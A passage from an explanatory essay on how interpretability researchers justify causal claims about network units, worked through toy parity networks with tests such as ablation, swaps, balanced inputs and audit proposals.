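This partly answers the sceptic, because D* depends on the claim. A researcher who cannot identify the whole mechanism may still be able to establish a claim that is true of every mechanism the tests have not ruled out. For example, all 24 mappings of the XOR circuit are compatible with b₂ being most active on the odd strings. However, the theorem covers only a given list of possible mechanisms, so a claim it supports may still be false if the true mechanism is not on the list.

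The amount of testing needed also depends on whether the claim covers one case or every case. In language models, showing that some small set of attention heads was enough required evidence about only one such set. Ruling out each head individually took roughly a thousand interventions per model, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Showing that a unit is a parity detector should likewise be much easier than showing that it is the only one.

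### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. For example, to conclude from the swap results that the single-carrier network normally uses p as parity, we have to assume that the swaps don't work through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers should state such assumptions openly. They examined ten papers from four areas of interpretability research, with one rater per paper.

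| Question | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make an explicit causal claim? | 2 do, but without naming what justifies it; 8 only imply one |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | None has a section for them; 6 discuss some; 4 state none |
| Does it test whether they hold? | None does fully; 3 do in part; 7 do not |
| Does it treat a good test score as enough to support the causal claim? | 5 do; 3 do in part; 2 do not |

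Both papers that avoid the last problem were written to criticise existing methods.

Lin and Liu chose the original ten papers deliberately and don't claim that they are representative. In a follow-up, two people rated 30 papers using only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year. They found no sections on identification assumptions, but these materials can't show whether the full texts have them. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers treated a test score as enough. One of Lin and Liu's criticisms of the original ten also looks doubtful. They fault Huang and colleagues' test of neuron descriptions for assuming that single neurons are the right causal units, but that test swapped groups of neurons and found no single neuron that was enough.

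The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask researchers who make causal claims to name their method of justification, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. For instance, a paper about p could say that its interpretation of the swap result rests on the assumption that the swap activates no dormant pathway, and that without this assumption the result shows only that p can control the answer.

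### Asking only for prediction and control

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one, as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues cite the dispute over swaps along directions and dormant pathways, where part of the defence was that the resulting explanations still let researchers do both.

This is a reasonable standard for someone who only wants to monitor or steer a network. They must still choose which predictions matter, because explanations that agree on ordinary inputs can disagree after an intervention, as "a₁ or a₂" and "a copy of a₁" do. Lin and Liu accept that interpretability can be engineering instead of causal science, but a paper that takes this approach should avoid causal language.

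### Adding axioms

Another response is to make the tests stricter. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to successive stages of the network. One function, α, translates the network's activations into the program's values, and another, γ, translates those values back into activations. The paper proposes four main axioms, each of which may fail on a small share of inputs, ε.

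- *Prefix equivalence.* At every stage, the values read from the network match those the program has computed from the original input.
- *Component equivalence.* Each step of the program, starting from values read from the network, gives the values read at the next stage.
- *Prefix replaceability.* Replacing all of the network up to a given stage with the program leaves the final output unchanged.
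- *Component replaceability.* Replacing one stage with the corresponding step of the program leaves the final output unchanged.

The prefix versions are included because small errors in separate steps can add up. Comparing internal values also excludes some rival mechanisms that give the right answer on every input. In one such mechanism, the first stage of the single-carrier network computes the XOR of the first two bits and the XOR of the last two. But the network's count units have the same values on 1100 and 1010, while the XORs differ. By direct calculation, no translation of the count units gives both XORs correctly on more than 10 of the 16 strings, so ε is at least 0.375.

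The axioms don't always determine which explanation is best. Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether any true-or-false setting of five variables satisfies a logical formula, and compared two explanations of the same 34 neurons. In the simpler explanation, each neuron activates if any of several settings satisfies the formula. The more flexible one uses decision trees, so a setting can also make a neuron less active. The table gives the upper estimates of ε for both explanations, in per cent.

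| Explanation of the neurons | Errors in the neurons' on-off pattern | Errors in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9 | 0.29 |
| Decision trees | 18.2 | 1.28 |

The decision trees describe the neurons better, but the simple explanation predicts the output better, so the reason to prefer one over the other depends on whether the goal is to label individual neurons or to predict answers.

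The axioms also apply to whole stages, so they are less decisive about a single unit. In the bystander network, α could read parity from p, while γ set both p and the count units to values that match that parity. All four axioms would hold perfectly, even though p has no effect on the output. If γ could change only p and had to keep the count units at their averages, s would stay at 0.5 and the network would output "even" for every string, which is wrong for eight of them. A claim about p therefore needs this restriction on γ.

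Palumbo and colleagues say their four axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient. They also propose a much stricter axiom, which they did not apply. It requires that translating the program back into a neural network reproduce the original weights.

### When two descriptions of a unit conflict

Pluralists accept several explanations of the same thing when these answer different questions or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues reply that the explanations in their study all have the same purpose and form, since each describes one network's outputs using logic gates. But even these explanations can be compatible. "NAND" and "NOR" both reduce the three activation levels of a₁ to two, and a researcher who reports all three levels doesn't have to choose between the two labels.

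The NAND and NOR descriptions of a₁ conflict if each is a claim about what later units use. If later units only distinguish 11 from the other inputs, the NAND description is right and the NOR description is wrong. If they also distinguish 00 from 01 and 10, a₁ works as a graded count and neither gate fully describes it.

The same distinction applies to p. "On for odd strings" and "on when one or three bits are on" describe the same response to four-bit strings, but they imply different responses to a longer string with five bits on. "Gets parity from the count units" and "gets parity from the XORs of two pairs" cannot both be true of p, because they describe different incoming connections, and those connections distinguish p from p′.

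## Which rival explanations have to be ruled out, and how

A researcher can't rule out every other description of a unit, but some rivals are simple enough that a trained network could easily implement them, and each looks like parity on certain inputs or in certain tests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a label depends on the contrast used to choose it. If the honest statements in a test set are also the formal ones, a feature that picks them out could represent either honesty or formality. To decide between two labels, the researcher needs inputs for which they imply different activations.

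### Inputs that are mostly off

The calculations so far have treated all sixteen strings as equally likely. Suppose instead that each of the four bits is on only 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 66 per cent of inputs have no bits on, and 29 per cent have exactly one. The count unit h₁, which is on when any bit is on, disagrees with parity only when two or four bits are on. It therefore matches parity on 95.1 per cent of inputs, compared with 9 of 16 when all strings are equally likely, and its correlation with parity rises from 0.26 to 0.89. The right baseline is also no longer 50 per cent but 70.5 per cent, because always answering "even" would be right that often.

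Interventions can mislead in the same way. In the count network, swapping h₁ between strings of different parity gives the donor's parity on only 16 of the 128 pairs. When both strings are drawn from the sparse inputs, the swap succeeds 93.1 per cent of the time, because it works whenever the even string is 0000, and among sparse inputs it usually is. Mean ablation is also less informative on sparse inputs. The average value of h₁ is then 0.34 instead of 15/16, which is too low to produce an "odd" answer, so the network outputs "even" for every string, just as the single-carrier network does without p.

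The remedy is to balance the test so that strings with zero, one, two, three and four bits on each make up a fifth of it. For every count unit, either the unit or its inverse then matches parity 60 per cent of the time, which is no better than always answering "even". Balancing also reveals the error in q, the unit that is wrong only on 1111. It matches parity on 99.99 per cent of the sparse inputs but only 80 per cent of the balanced ones. A researcher who sampled sparse inputs at random would need about 30,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing 1111, so it is much easier to construct the rare strings.

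A network trained only on sparse inputs may never have seen some of the strings in a balanced test. It may even rely on h₁ because "any bit on" nearly always gave the right answer in training. Testing the unit on the rare strings is still fair, because calling it a parity detector implies that it tracks parity on those strings too.

### Copies of one input bit

The parity of an integer is its last bit in binary (6 is 110 and 7 is 111), so a unit that copies this bit identifies odd integers perfectly without using any other bit. The parity of a string is whether its number of on bits is odd, and the same unit gets this right on only 8 of the 16 four-bit strings.

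*Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (Mutlu, 2026) shows how such a copy can make a method seem to have discovered more than it has. The method treats each integer from 0 to 10,000 as a 32-bit signal, uses a wavelet transform to separate coarse from fine variation, and sorts the results into clusters. Labelled examples then determine which clusters count as odd. The method, which doesn't use a neural network, correctly classified 84.26 per cent of 2,001 new integers.

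On a separate validation set, masking the last bit reduced accuracy from 83.20 to 48.15 per cent, which is consistent with guessing. Mutlu also kept all 32 bits but swapped the last one with a bit in another position. Accuracy then ranged from about 53 to 98.60 per cent, depending on the position. The signal contained the same information each time, so these differences came from how easily the method could recover one particular bit. Mutlu concludes that wavelets did not discover the arithmetic rule for parity.

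Masking can show that a unit's response depends on a bit, but it can't show whether the unit only reads that bit or computes parity, since a parity computation would also depend on its inputs. A different encoding can separate the two explanations. In base 3, no single digit determines whether a number is odd. Every power of 3 is odd, so a number is odd exactly when its digits add up to an odd number. For example, 5 is written 12, and its digits add up to 3, while 8 is written 22, and its digits add up to 4. Among the 81 numbers with up to four base-3 digits, a unit that only checked whether the last digit was 1 would be right on 42.

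Testing for parity in base 3 often requires training a new network, because a network trained on binary numbers usually can't read base 3. Success would show that this kind of network can compute integer parity, but not what the original unit did. To test the original unit, the researcher can flip the last bit and each of the other bits separately. If only flipping the last bit changes the unit's activation, "copies the last bit" is a more informative label than "parity detector".

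### Units that respond to some odd strings

Researchers often name a unit after the inputs that activate it most strongly. Consider a unit in the second hidden layer that turns on when h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5, that is, when exactly one bit is on. The four strings that activate it are all odd, so a list of its strongest examples would support the label "parity detector". But it is off for the other four odd strings, which have three bits on, so it matches parity on only 12 of the 16 strings.

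In the rerun of the 1986 experiment, one hidden unit had both positive and negative incoming weights, so its response depended on which bits were on as well as how many. According to cybertronai, this unit responds strongly only to some of the odd strings.

That description can't be exactly right, because the unit receives the bits directly. If two odd strings exchange values at a position where they differ, both become even. For example, exchanging the second bit of 1000 and 1110 gives 1100 and 1010. The two pairs contain the same bits in the same positions, so the unit's total input over each pair is the same. If the unit's activation function is nondecreasing, at least one of the even strings must therefore activate it at least as strongly as the weaker of the two odd strings. This means at most one odd string can rank above every even string, so a list of two or more odd examples must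 omit an even string that activates the unit at least as strongly as one of them.

In language models, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also show a different pattern depending on the collection of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT. Neuron 221 at first seemed to be related to song titles. Its strongest examples among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset followed a different pattern, and those from a collection of books followed a third. Each list was consistent, so the researchers could not have discovered the problem from any one of them.

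Inputs generated to maximise a unit's activation can be just as unrepresentative. Morcos and Leavitt retell the example of a neuron that responds to white noise, the random speckle on an untuned television. The "optimal" image for that neuron may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that usually activate it.

The remedy is to choose examples by whether the label applies to them, regardless of the unit's activation. For parity, that means checking every odd string, or a balanced sample when there are too many to check.

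### The parity of only some bits

Unit x computes only the XOR of the first two bits, but it passes the ablation test for a parity unit, as described earlier. Its output also matches four-bit parity on 82 per cent of the sparse inputs, because the last two bits are usually both off.

A researcher can make the opposite mistake and discard x because it has no correlation with four-bit parity on uniform inputs, even though it is a step towards computing it. Comparing each unit with the parity of every non-empty subset of the bits avoids this. Four bits have fifteen such subsets, and on uniform inputs x has a correlation of 1 with the parity of the first two bits and 0 with the other fourteen.

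Forty bits have about 1.1 trillion subsets, so single-bit flips are more practical for longer strings. Flipping either of the first two bits always changes x, and flipping either of the other two never does, so only the first two belong in the label. Checking the unit's values would then show whether it computes the parity of those two bits or some other function of them.

### Units that follow the network's answer

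When a network always gives the right answer, a unit that represents parity and one that represents the network's decision have the same value on every input. Swapping a unit's value between inputs may not distinguish them either, because changing either unit's value could change the output.

Inputs that the network misclassifies can help show whether the unit follows parity or the network's decision. Suppose the network classifies 1111 as odd. If the unit still indicates "even", it follows parity and not the decision. If the unit also indicates "odd", the result is ambiguous, because the unit could be following the decision, or it could be a faulty parity unit that caused the mistake, as q would in a network whose output depended only on q.

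A second task can help distinguish a parity unit from one that tracks the network's decision. The researcher could add an input bit that reverses the question, so that the network must turn its output on for even strings instead of odd ones. A parity unit should keep the same values under both questions, while a decision unit should reverse on all sixteen strings. Asking whether at least three bits are on would be less useful, because the right answer differs from parity on only five strings. Training a network on a second task may change the unit, so the researcher has to repeat the original tests on the new network.

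### Memorised answers

A network could also match parity by storing the right answer for each training string. The usual check is to hold some strings out of training. A unit that responds at random to new strings has a 1/16 chance, or about 6 per cent, of getting four held-out strings right, and a 1/32 chance of getting five right. Four-bit strings are therefore a poor setting for this test. If training uses all sixteen, a table of answers and a general rule give the same response to every possible input, so only the weights can distinguish them.

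Longer strings make the test much stronger. Parity also suits this test unusually well because memorisation can do worse than chance. A unit that gives each new string the value of the most similar training string will be wrong whenever the two strings differ by a single bit.

A test on held-out inputs can also miss a failure if they all come from the same range as the training data. Mutlu's method was right on 84.26 per cent of held-out integers from that range, but on only 59.69 per cent of those between 100,001 and 1,000,000, where it misclassified about 80 per cent of the even numbers as odd. New versions that Mutlu fitted to larger numbers reached 78 to 88 per cent, so the original version had learned boundaries that suited small numbers. An earlier version of the experiment had a simpler problem, because it used the same labels to decide which clusters were odd and to measure accuracy.

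### Running the tests together

It is better to write down the predictions before seeing the results, because a researcher who chooses the pass marks afterwards can make almost any candidate look good. Suppose the single-carrier network also has a second output, copied from h₁, that indicates whether any bit is on. If p in this network is a parity detector with the role claimed for it, the five tests should give the following results.

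1. *Profile.* The unit is off, on, off, on and off as the count rises from zero to four, with the same value on every string that has a given count.
2. *Selective ablation.* Holding p at 0, and then at 1, leaves 8 of the 16 parity answers correct each time, while all 16 answers from the second output stay correct.
3. *Swap.* The parity output changes on all 128 pairs with different parity and on none of the 128 with the same parity.
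4. *Saliency.* Flipping any bit of any string reverses the unit, and whether a bit turns the unit on or off depends on the other bits.
5. *Weights.* Deleting the connection from h₁, h₂, h₃ or h₄ to p leaves 8, 9, 12 or 15 correct parity answers respectively.

The profile comes first because it is easy to measure and the interventions can't replace it. Suppose a network's first layer has a single unit c, whose activation is the number of bits that are on. Four threshold units read c, and the output combines them with alternating signs. Holding c at any of its ordinary values leaves 8 of the 16 answers correct. Replacing its value with the one from another string makes the output match that string's parity on all 256 pairs, and exchanging values between strings of the same parity doesn't change the output. These tests can't distinguish c from p. But c's profile is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, so it carries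 the count, and later units compute the parity.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends a broader protocol. Its causal tests measure whether a component is necessary, whether it is sufficient on its own, whether swaps have the expected effect, and whether the component influences only one behaviour. The protocol also includes comparing the necessity and sufficiency results with those for random components of the same size, and checking that findings survive changes such as a new random seed.

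The *necessity* score, which is one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it, can mislead when applied to parity, because guessing gets half the answers right. Ablating p reduces the network's accuracy to chance, yet p scores only 1 − 8/16 = 0.5. Measuring performance above chance gives the more sensible score of 1.

*Specificity* is a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on the target and control behaviours. With the second output as the control, zero ablation gives p a specificity of 1 and h₁ a specificity of about 0.35, but a poorly chosen control would not have revealed this difference. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not uniquely correct and that their thresholds may be arbitrary.

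### What each pattern of results means

The results can support four different claims about a unit. A unit *follows* parity if its profile separates odd from even strings. It *is needed for* parity if holding it fixed causes the network to make mistakes, whichever of the unit's ordinary values we choose. It *carries* parity if it follows parity and its value determines the network's answer in swaps. It *computes* parity if saliency and the weights show how it produces parity from inputs that do not already encode it.

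Some combinations of results are impossible. A unit that computes parity must also follow it, although the network's output may not depend on the unit. If every swap makes the network output the donor's parity, then holding the unit at any value it normally takes must make the network give the same answer for every string. These constraints leave nine possible patterns of results, counting saliency and weights as one test.

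| Profile | Ablation | Swap | Saliency and weights | Example | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | pass | p in the single-carrier network | Follows, is needed for, carries and computes parity |
| pass | pass | pass | fail | A copy of p that is the output's only input | Follows, is needed for and carries parity |
| pass | pass | fail | pass | p, if h₄ can also force the answer "even" | Follows, is needed for and computes parity |
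| pass | pass | fail | fail | A copy of p in the same position | Follows and is needed for parity |
| pass | fail | fail | pass | p in the bystander network, or p₁ in the duplicate network | Follows and computes parity |
| pass | fail | fail | fail | A copy of p that nothing uses | Follows parity |
| fail | pass | pass | fail | c, the exact count | Is needed for parity, but carries the count |
| fail | pass | fail | fail | h₁ in the count network, or x | Is needed for parity, but follows something else |
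| fail | fail | fail | fail | A unit with no role in the answer | No claim about parity |

In the third row, swapping p gives the donor's parity on 120 of the 128 pairs with different parity. The other eight are the pairs in which 1111 receives p from an odd donor, and they fail because h₄ keeps the answer at "even". Reporting how many pairs fail and which ones is more useful than reporting only that the test failed, because the failures can show what else the network uses.

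The fifth row covers both an unused unit and a duplicated one, and a researcher can tell them apart by removing units together. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that backup components in large language models can hide a component's role in a similar way. The last row has the same weakness, because a redundant copy of x would also fail all four tests.

Passing the test in every column doesn't establish how widely the label applies. The evidence in the first row covers only four-bit strings in one network, so it doesn't show how p would respond to a fifth bit or whether another training run would produce a similar unit.

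### How papers word such claims

According to a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, published claims often use stronger verbs than the experiments support. They classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers using the three levels of Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causation. The lowest level covers observed associations, the middle level covers the effects of an intervention, and the highest covers what would have happened to the same input under a different condition.

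They compared the level of evidence each method provides with the level implied by the claim's wording. For example, a probe provides evidence of an association, but they placed the verb "encodes" at the highest level. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent used wording above the level of the method, 41.1 per cent by one level and 12.4 per cent by two. Such wording was about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain it.

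The percentage depends heavily on how one reads ordinary phrases. Treating some conventional wording as harmless lowered it to 47.0 per cent, and Joshi and colleagues consider 47 to 54 per cent the robust range. They counted "may encode" at the same level as "encodes". Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main classifications with human oversight, but when it classified the claims again with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in only 41.9 per cent. Seven language models all assigned the same level to the wording for just 34.4 per cent of claims.

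Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their instructions for classifying claims put it at the highest level, while their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. This makes the exact percentage doubtful, but it also supports the broader complaint that readers can't tell how strong a claim such verbs express. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the gap as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

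They would also object to using ablation to claim that a unit "is needed for" parity, because they place claims of necessity at the highest level. This seems too strict for a small network with no randomness, since we can run it on the same string with and without the unit's normal value and observe both answers. We must still specify the replacement values and inputs, and the result doesn't show whether the network could have learned parity without that unit.

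Under their checklist, researchers record what they measured, which alternatives remain, what they varied to test robustness, and where the conclusion applies. For p, the last entry might be "all four-bit strings in this network". This is more precise than an unexplained "represents parity", and readers can see which result would contradict the claim.

### A proposal for auditing claims

Careful wording doesn't help much if later criticism is hard to find. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly correct but couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

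One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and objections, and revise them after publication. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Software would record which results each claim depends on, so that readers could see when one of those results failed. For example, the claim that h₁ detects parity might depend on its 95.1 per cent match with parity. If someone showed that most of the test strings had at most one bit on, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful.

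A hypothetical study of a model that flags possible heart attacks shows what an audit could find. The study's experiments seem sound and a small replication succeeds, but it measures only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the central claim, although the rest of the study is well designed.

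Lan and colleagues respond to five objections.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Practical success is enough. | Researchers still have to define success and check that their tests represent real use. |
| Standards restrict research. | Guidelines should set only minimal, justified requirements and remain open to revision. |
| Good guidelines are hard to define. | They can cover basic practices without fixing one threshold for every case, and record uncertainty where a check is impossible. |
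| It is too early for standards. | Starting now would expose disagreements before the field becomes too large to organise. |
| Methods change too quickly. | General methods such as activation patching are likely to last. |

The answer about thresholds suits parity well. A guideline could require a balanced test without setting the score a unit must reach in a noisy language model. The answer about restriction is less convincing, because even a minimal checklist can become a formality. Lan and colleagues tried an automated checker on a short example explanation of a circuit. It marked eight of ten requirements as met and noted that the explanation lacked tests with several random seeds and tests of alternative choices when simplifying the circuit. The checker looks for evidence in the written explanation without repeating the experiments, so a confident description of a bad test could still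 pass.

The platform also needs many active users, which Lan and colleagues say they have not yet gathered. Barez and colleagues support the call for common standards but say the discussion is still largely conceptual.
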